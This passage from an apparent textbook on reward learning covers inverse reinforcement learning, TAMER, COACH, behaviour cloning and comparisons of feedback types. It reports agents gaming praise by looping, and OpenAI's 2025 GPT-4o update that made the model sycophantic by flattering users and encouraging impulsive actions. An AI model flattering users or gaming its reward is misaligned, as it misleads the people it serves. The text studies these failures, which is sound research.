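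A robot can be uncertain about the reward and still act unsafely. Suppose it treats rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for a lava cell as equally plausible. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected return will treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample plausible rewards and choose the path with the highest return when each step was scored by its lowest sampled reward. Their robot reliably went around the lava in the simple version of the task.

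The same method also worked when the evidence conflicted. In another version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The designer's reward relied on one sensor, although a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

A more realistic version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each cell and no label for lava. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. When a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, both the cautious robot and one that took the reward literally did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to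 find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

The cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Their method also needs a description of the training environment and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether real designers make the kind of errors the model assumes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a related idea to training, preparing a single policy for every reward that correlates well enough with the true one.

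### Is a demonstration worth more than a comparison?

An agent that can ask for any signal should ask for the one likely to be most informative. A demonstration seems more informative than a comparison, because the person chooses one route over every other, while in a comparison they reject only one alternative. Even a perfectly reliable answer to a question with two options provides at most one bit of information.

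Jeon and colleagues let a simulated agent in grid worlds choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. Each time, it asked for whichever would rule out more candidate rewards. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons were best later, for settling the details. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer queries than comparisons alone.

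That experiment treated every answer as infallible. Ghosal and colleagues measured the expected information from each signal at different levels of rationality and found that the ranking depends on how reliable the person is. Demonstrations taught the agent more when the person was highly reliable, but otherwise comparisons taught it more, even with the same β for both signals. An unreliable demonstrator can choose from many routes, most of which may reveal little about the reward. With a comparison, the agent picks the two options and can make sure that either answer is useful. The common advice to start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons therefore holds only if the demonstrator is competent.

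*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration or correction shows only that one run is better than others from the same starting state, but a person can compare any two runs. The result doesn't establish which signal is better when a person has time for only ten answers.

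### Six signals in ten environments

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback on a larger scale. The experiments used six simulated bodies that learn to walk, run, hop or swim, as well as one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. A program that knew the true reward gave the feedback.

| Signal | What the simulated teacher supplied |
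| --- | --- |
| Ratings | A score from 1 to 10, based on the true return of a short segment |
| Comparisons | The segment with the higher true return, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstrations | A segment by a trained expert agent, to be preferred to random behaviour |
| Corrections | An expert segment from the same starting point as a weaker agent's, to be preferred to the weaker one |
| Descriptions | The average true reward for a group of similar states and actions |
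| Descriptive preferences | The better of two such groups |

Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptive signals. The researchers used each signal to train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the true reward. They then trained a new agent on the predictions alone and measured how much true reward it earned.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. In three environments, some signals produced agents as good as the experts. For the swimmer and for Ant, a four-legged walker, the agents did much worse than ones trained on the true reward. Other signals matched or outperformed comparisons here, although comparisons are the usual choice for training language models.

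Descriptions did well largely because they were simulated. A comparison between two segments shows only which had the higher total reward, whereas a simulated description gives the reward model the average true reward for one kind of step, as a number. A person who could supply 10,000 such numbers accurately would have nearly written out the true reward function, which is what people find difficult. The study also used the same number of labels for each signal, although a real person might make several comparisons in the time it takes to give one demonstration. Its ranking is therefore a poor guide to which signal to ask a person for.

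Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. For Ant, the correlation was high but the trained agent was mediocre. For a humanoid, agents performed nearly as well as experts despite lower correlations, particularly when the reward model had learned from demonstrations. The rewards that language models wrote in the BIRD tests showed the same mismatch.

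To imitate human error, the researchers added random noise to the simulated answers. In the two environments they examined most closely, noise reduced the reward model's correlation with the true reward more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the trained agent, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise stops the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs of segments that are almost equally good.

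Modelling human error as random noise understates it. Random noise mostly changes the answers to close comparisons, but people also misread instructions and press the wrong button when the difference is obvious. They may also repeat the same mistake, which more data would not average out. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring how people err with each signal and basing future simulations on those measurements.

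### Combining signals

In reward-rational choice, the agent combines several signals by multiplying the probabilities of the person's choices, using a separate β for each kind of signal. This assumes that the choices are independent of one another once the reward is known.

In the coffee example, the first answer raised the probability of B to 0.77 when β was 1. Suppose the person later switches the robot off as it speeds along with a full cup. Stopping would return 1 under either reward, while continuing would return 2 under A and 0 under B. Someone with reward B would therefore switch the robot off with probability 0.73, compared with 0.27 for someone with reward A. Seeing the person do so raises the probability of B to about 0.90.

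Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They wrote a reward that worked in two training scenes, but many other rewards fitted the same behaviour and led to bad paths in two new scenes. Adding one improved path and one comparison ruled out every reward that failed in the new scenes. They chose these signals by hand, so the demonstration shows that signals can complement each other but doesn't establish how many an agent would usually need.

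Metz and colleagues tried the simpler method of training a separate reward model on each signal and averaging the models' predictions. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average did as well as the best single signal. For another two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single signal. In smaller preliminary experiments, corrections were the weakest signal, and every pair of signals without them did better than either signal alone.

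Baur and colleagues argue that averaging separately trained reward models works poorly because the models use different scales and may include different shaping. Their method, MAVRL, fits one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops at the same time, with a separate choice model for each type of feedback. They tested it in three grid worlds and three control tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. MAVRL scored 93.5 in Lunar Lander, compared with 59.9 for averaging, and 95.3 in a grid world with a trap, compared with 47.3 for averaging.

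Maps of the learned rewards show why combining the signals helps. Demonstrations made the agent confident about the reward along the expert's route but left it uncertain about most of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes gave a high reward to places that runs only passed through. Ratings identified the goal and little around it, and stops marked the dangerous areas. No single signal was best in every environment, and the combination of all four was best or nearly best in four of the six. In Lunar Lander, however, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, well above the combination.

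Combining signals helped partly because it provided more labels in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single signal in the control tasks, but in the grid worlds it was often better to use all the labels on one informative signal.

All the feedback was again simulated, but the researchers also tested what happens when the agent's assumptions about its teacher are wrong. In two of the grid worlds, the combination kept at least 90 per cent of its score when the agent misjudged the errors in comparisons, ratings or stops. But overestimating the demonstrator's reliability cut the score by half or more, even though the agent had only one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops.

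## How do agents learn from praise and blame?

The teachers in those experiments were programs that knew the true reward. A real person training an agent live watches it act and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". Unlike a rating, which scores a finished run, this feedback arrives while the agent is still acting and usually concerns the last thing it did. Counting "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1 and running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the numbers often fails, because the agent can find a way to collect praise without doing the task.

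### Walking in circles for praise

Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk up a four-step path and go into the house without crossing the garden. The owner gives 0.5 for each step up the path, −0.5 for each step across the garden, and a treat worth 1 for going in, which ends the session. From the door, two steps across the garden lead back to the start of the path. A dog that keeps going round gets two scoldings and four praises per lap:

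2 × (−0.5) + 4 × 0.5 = +1

Without discounting, the dog can collect unlimited reward by never going in. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 16 to a dog at the door, compared with 1 for going in. Going in is better only if the discount factor is below about 0.9. The bicycle that collected bonuses by going back and forth had the same problem, but its designer had made a mistake, while the dog's owner reacts sensibly to every step.

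Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people create such loops. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs in a small garden like this one. Each person responded to 24 single moves, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each person's responses along a six-step loop through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight rounds. The total for the same loop averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of them. The dogs followed a script, so none could exploit the loop.

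In the first experiment, 92 per cent of participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. But they used praise to comment on behaviour rather than as an incentive. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised almost any step on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog that wanted praise could collect it by pacing up and down. Only one of the 39 people gave feedback suited to an agent that adds up its rewards. Most of Booth's experts made a similar mistake when they scored each state separately. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later examined the same contrast in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

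### Predicting what the person will approve of

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a method that avoids the loop by considering only the person's next response. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the person will approve of action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. At the door, the dog would compare 1 for going in with −0.5 for stepping into the garden, and go in.

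An agent that chooses the action it predicts will earn the most immediate praise is in effect using a discount factor of 0. It doesn't need to plan ahead if the person giving feedback has already considered where each action leads. It also needs little random exploration, because each "bad" lowers the praise it predicts for that action until another action has a higher prediction.

The agent still has to work out which action the person meant. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Several actions go by before anyone can press a key. Knox and Stone assumed that the person's reaction takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each recent action receives credit equal to the probability that the person was responding to it:

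| Time of the action before the key press | Credit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |

If h is the feedback and cᵢ is the credit for the i-th recent action, the prediction error is

error = h − Σ cᵢ · Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The agent adjusts Ĥ to reduce this error, and the actions given the most credit contribute most to the change. When the person gives no feedback, the agent leaves Ĥ unchanged, since the person may have stopped watching.

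Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, after two practice runs each. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best of the published methods that Knox and Stone used for comparison had cleared about five lines by then. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Other algorithms eventually played far better without a human trainer, and one cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

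In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 attempts. In the second and third runs, the agents did better than a standard algorithm over the first five attempts and about equally well afterwards. The algorithm had been tuned for performance over all 20 attempts. TAMER's advantage in both tasks was a fast start, which people who couldn't program were able to provide.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to Atari Bowling, using a neural network to predict approval from the pixels on the screen. The network learned in advance to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 responses per session, and the agent stored each response so that it could learn from it repeatedly. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. On average, the agents overtook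 the trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time had scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

The timing of credit mattered here too. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their responses came two to four seconds after the throw. The agent learned better when Warnell and colleagues spread credit evenly over roughly the previous four seconds than when they used a distribution concentrated on shorter delays. Bowling, the only game they tested, suits this kind of teaching because the result of a throw is visible within seconds and is easier to judge than the throw is to make.

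### How far ahead should the agent look?

TAMER considers only the next human response, and earlier systems had also discounted human feedback more heavily than is usual for written rewards. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested whether such heavy discounting was necessary. They took the approval models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used them as ordinary reward functions with different discount factors. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted praise but did the task worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with no discounting, all 19 did.

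Those trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent, so their feedback may have suited it. In a second experiment, online participants trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. The agents had to reach a goal in a 30-cell grid world, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each session ended after five successes or 300 steps. Among the 42 people whose data the researchers kept, success again fell as the discount factor rose. For 35 of them, the feedback around at least one loop added up to a positive total, so an agent that didn't discount would have earned more reward by circling than by reaching the goal.

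People adapted somewhat to far-sighted agents. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, whereas everyone who trained a fully short-sighted agent gave more praise. One participant complained that the agent hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But constant punishment is an unnatural way to teach, and it fails if the agent can also end a run quickly by reaching a bad outcome.

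The designer can also remove the incentive to circle by sending the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, instead of ending the run, and letting it continue to earn reward. In the garden example, going in would then bring a treat followed by four praised steps back to the door, for a total of 3 in five steps. A lap through the garden earns only 1 in six steps. Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form, with usable data from 107 people. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 now succeeded about as often as short-sighted ones.

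The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, but none of those trained with a factor below 0.9 did. A short-sighted agent has learned which moves the person likes, so it may fail when those moves no longer work.

This success depended on an algorithm that could update its estimates for all 30 cells many times per step. Larger tasks make that impossible, so Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that planned only from the agent's current position, and success fell sharply. Because most feedback was positive, the agent valued places it had visited above unexplored ones and tended to stay near them. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning from praise as a research problem.

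### Praise for doing better than before

TAMER assumes that a person's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that it does. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. Each person first saw the dog behave badly (straight through the green), alright (a safe detour) or well (the shortest safe route). Everyone then saw the dog begin the detour and rated that step from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

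MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles a quantity known as the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. The advantage is therefore positive for an action that improves on the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the three routes have returns of 2, 6 and 10. The advantage of each then depends on what the dog usually does:

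| The dog's usual route | Through the green (2) | Safe detour (6) | Shortest safe route (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the green | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Safe detour | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Shortest safe route | −8 | −4 | 0 |

A dog that takes a detour deserves praise if it usually takes a worse route, and criticism if it usually takes a better one. Praise for the best route also fades to zero once the dog always takes it, which fits the common observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves.

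Advantage only partly matches the experiment's results. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet people gave this their lowest average score. They may have been comparing the dog with the goal they had in mind as well as with its past behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and π(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s, the update is

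Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Changing the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. If a person's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may still be better.

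One of the researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. The trainer used a controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4, which the algorithm applied to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to those before them. The weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for +1 and −1 but only about every four minutes for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a long sequence of actions at once. After teaching the robot to follow a ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

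TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still by pressing the reward key rapidly, which gave staying a high predicted score. Later, a single weaker reward for staying lowered that score below the one for moving forward, so the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for an action makes that action more likely. But the trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to tasks in Minecraft, where the agent learned from raw pixels.

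### Praise as evidence about the best action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each response as a possibly mistaken statement about whether an action is the right one. Suppose the person's labels are correct with probability C, and Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

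C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 0.985. With C at 0.55, the same lead gives only 0.65. However many labels the agent receives, they never become a reward it could collect by walking in circles. Kong and Yang's bound on the number of queries also uses binary labels (see "How much feedback does theory say is needed?").

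The method can combine these labels with what the agent learns from a written reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability based on the labels by the probability based on experience, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. Suppose the probabilities based on experience are 0.4 for action A and 0.6 for action B, while those based on the labels are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The products are 0.32 for A and 0.12 for B, so the agent picks A with probability 0.73.

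Griffith and colleagues tested this in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher rather than people. Each agent played 300 games and learned from both the teacher's feedback and the game's score. In the table, 0 means no better than learning from the score alone, and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Use of the feedback | Pac-Man, every action labelled correctly | Frogger, every action labelled correctly | Pac-Man, half labelled, 80% correct | Frogger, half labelled, 80% correct |
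| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added to the game's reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Added to the score for each action when choosing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Policy shaping was clearly best with perfect feedback. With imperfect feedback, it was best in Frogger but worst of these three in Pac-Man, even though it was given the true value of C and the others used settings tuned for perfect feedback.

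The simulated teacher also said "right" only for the best action. The people in MacGlashan's experiment tended to praise a detour when it was an improvement. Policy shaping would count that praise as evidence that the detour is best, and the person would later have to give as many "wrong" labels to cancel it.

### Thumbs-up data and flattery

Language models also learn from approval, on a much larger scale. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

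OpenAI's early assessment was that the reward based on user feedback, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. The company did not isolate the effect of this feedback from that of the update's other changes, which involved memory and fresher data and had each looked beneficial on their own.

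TAMER can ignore future rewards because its human trainer has a task in mind and judges each action by where it leads. A ChatGPT user usually rates an answer soon after reading it, when flattery is pleasant and nobody knows yet whether the advice was good, so a learner that ignored future rewards would not have solved this problem.

The tests before release had the same weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded positively.

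OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try models early.

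These measures mostly make it easier to catch a flawed reward before release. OpenAI also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was revising how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would carry heavy weight. That would bring back the credit problem that TAMER's trainers avoid by responding within seconds. A user who is satisfied or unhappy after a month may be reacting to any of hundreds of answers, or to something unrelated to the model.

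## How do agents learn from demonstrations and corrections?

An agent that learns from praise has to work out which of its actions the person meant. A demonstration avoids this problem because the agent can record what the person did in each state. It can then copy those actions, a method called behaviour cloning, or it can infer the reward that the person seems to be pursuing and find its own way to earn it.

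The difference between copying a demonstrator's actions and inferring the reward behind them matters when conditions change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car can't drive down a highway by repeating a demonstrator's path, because the traffic is different each time. A cloned policy can handle situations like those in the recording, but a reward for saving time and avoiding close passes also applies in situations the demonstrator never met.

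### Why copying errors accumulate

Behaviour cloning treats a recording of a person's behaviour as ordinary training data, with each state as the input and the person's action as the correct output. This causes problems because the agent's own actions determine which states it sees next.

Suppose a cloned driver makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds. In situations like those in the recording, each decision has a 0.0001 probability of being a mistake. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the driver would average 0.1 mistakes per drive. But one mistake may leave the car half out of its lane, where the human driver never was, so the agent has no example to copy. If every later decision is then wrong too, the average rises to about 48. For a drive twice as long, it is about 187, nearly four times as many.

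Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it may make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the agent trains a policy on the recording.
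2. The agent runs that policy, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken.
3. The agent adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cloned driver's error rate is still 0.0001 and a mistake loses at most 5 points when the expert takes over, the extra loss is at most about 0.5 points per drive. When even the expert couldn't recover from a mistake, u grows with the length of the task and the advantage disappears. The expert also has to be available throughout training.

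Later work found that plain copying can do better than the T²ε limit suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to give the expert's actions a high probability. They bounded the error over whole trajectories instead of scaling up the error at each step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the reward lost by copying grows only in proportion to the length of the task, and it doesn't grow at all if the total available reward stays fixed. The result assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose from, and that the learner uses one policy for all time steps. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

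Robots can still face a harder problem, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces, which a learner never copies exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length, even when the robot's motion would settle down if left alone. The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The actions that steady one destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the expert closely will make one of them drift. The simulated walker in Foster's tests also had continuous actions, and these two systems are a worst case built for the proof, so exponential growth may not be typical.

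The result may help explain two techniques now common in robotics. Diffusion policies draw actions from a learned distribution, and action chunking commits the robot to several actions at a time. In a simulation of the difficult system, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Researchers usually justify diffusion policies by the need to represent experts who do a task in several ways, but here the policies helped even though the expert did the task in only one way.

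Simchowitz and colleagues say imitation is one of the most popular ways to train robots and is increasingly used for models that predict words or lines of a proof. Words are discrete, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them. But a language model can still copy faults in its examples, such as the wrong patches that Rajan found in a coding agent's training data.

### Finding a reward that explains the behaviour

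Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the agent knows the environment and the expert's action in every state. They looked for a reward under which no other action would have been better.

Let a* be the expert's action in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a once and then following the expert's policy. Because the policy is fixed, every Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards R(s), so requiring Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) gives a linear inequality in those rewards. Abel and colleagues used this linearity to check whether a set of policies has a matching reward.

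Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, so Ng and Russell choose the one that maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, next-best action)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

with a cap on the size of each reward. The first sum favours rewards that make the expert's choices clearly better than the alternatives. The second favours simple rewards that are zero in most states, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. A linear program solves the problem efficiently. Both preferences are only rules of thumb for choosing among explanations, though, and neither is evidence about what the expert wanted. The method also needs changes when the expert makes mistakes.

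### Matching the demonstrator's results

Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can do as well as the demonstrator without finding the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where w lists the weights and μ(π) lists the average discounted feature totals under π. Two policies with the same average totals therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

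The algorithm searches for a policy whose totals match the demonstrator's. Consider a driver on a road with slow lorries, where only two features matter and there are three ways to drive:

| Driving style | Minutes saved | Close passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Brisk | 4 | 1 |
| Reckless | 5 | 5 |

The driver always drives briskly. The agent starts with the cautious policy, and we ignore discounting.

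1. The agent subtracts its own totals from the driver's and uses the difference, (4, 1), as reward weights. These weights reward close passes, because the driver makes more of them than the cautious policy does.
2. It trains a policy on that reward. Brisk driving scores 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 and reckless driving scores 25, so the agent learns to drive recklessly.
3. It finds the mixture of its policies that comes closest to the driver's totals. This is half cautious and half reckless, with totals of (2.5, 2.5).
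4. The difference from the driver is now (1.5, −1.5), which penalises close passes. Brisk driving scores 4.5 and the other two score 0, so the agent learns to drive briskly. Its totals match the driver's and the search stops.

This is the simpler of two versions of the algorithm. In both, if the final totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the return is also within ε of the demonstrator's return, for any true weights of length at most 1.

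Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that caused as many as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and 0.234 for the nasty one. The experiment was more a demonstration than a test, because there was no true reward to measure the results against and the researchers picked each policy by inspection from those the algorithm had produced.

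### Allowing for mistakes

Real drivers are less consistent. Suppose that over ten trips the driver is brisk seven times, cautious twice and reckless once, for an average of 3.3 minutes saved and 1.2 close passes. No single style has these averages, so the agent has to mix several policies to match them. With more routes available, many mixtures would match.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which matches the totals while assuming nothing else about the driver's preferences. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives each path ζ the probability

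P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ · f(ζ′))

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the reward weights, and the sum covers every possible path ζ′. This is the Boltzmann choice model, with every path in the choice set. The agent looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable by repeatedly moving θ in the direction

average totals in the demonstrations − average totals the model predicts

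In the example, the agent starts with both weights at zero, so it predicts each style a third of the time, with averages of 3 minutes saved and 2 close passes. The driver averages 0.3 more minutes saved and 0.8 fewer close passes, so the first step raises the weight on time saved and lowers the weight on close passes. The weights end at about 0.46 and −0.60, where the agent's predicted averages match the driver's exactly. With these weights, one close pass is as bad as losing 1.3 minutes.

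The driver's lapses made this estimate possible. If the driver had been brisk on every trip, any penalty between a quarter of a minute and four minutes per close pass would have explained the behaviour equally well. The lapses narrow that range because, in the model, people make small mistakes more often than large ones. The estimate is wrong if the reckless trip happened because the driver was late for a train.

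A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards to find how often the driver is expected to use each road. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They then gave the algorithm the start and end of 7,403 new trips. The route it predicted as most likely shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The best earlier method of inferring rewards reached 77.7 per cent, so most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' preferences rather than from the new algorithm.

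### What demonstrations leave open

A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration if we assume only that the expert acts optimally. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as does potential-based shaping. No number of demonstrations in one environment can remove all of this ambiguity about the true reward.

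How much remains depends on what the agent observes and how it assumes people choose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for unlimited data from a fixed environment, with β known wherever choices are noisy:

| What the agent observes | What it still can't determine |
| --- | --- |
| All the best actions in every state | Anything about the reward beyond which actions are best |
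| How often a Boltzmann demonstrator takes each action in every state | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann comparisons between complete runs | Shaping that changes every return by the same amount, and rewards for steps no run can reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons between any two pieces of runs | Rewards for impossible steps only |

If a learner sees all of an expert's best actions, it can rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, unless all actions are equally good. With a zero reward, the expert would have no preferences and would sometimes take every available action. A Boltzmann demonstrator, who makes worse mistakes less often, reveals more because the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it is. For the same reason, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, which give only the order of the options. Noise loses these advantages if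 people's mistakes don't follow the assumed model.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. An agent that stays in the environment where it learned needs only a reward function whose best policy is the right one, and most of these sources provide that. Moving to a new environment is riskier. Suppose overtaking on a dry road succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a scrape. One reward function gives 10 for success and −90 for a scrape, and another gives 0 for both. Both average 0, so they lead to identical driving. On ice, where half of all attempts end in a scrape, the first averages −40 and the second still averages 0.

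Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem can be as bad as possible. If an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value. The proof applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as in the overtaking example.

### Demonstrations in several environments

Watching the same person in different conditions narrows the range of rewards that could explain their behaviour. For the driver who is always brisk, the penalty for a close pass could be anything from a quarter of a minute to four minutes. On a second road, one close pass saves two minutes, and the driver overtakes. On a third it saves one minute, and the driver stays behind the lorry, so the penalty must be between one and two minutes.

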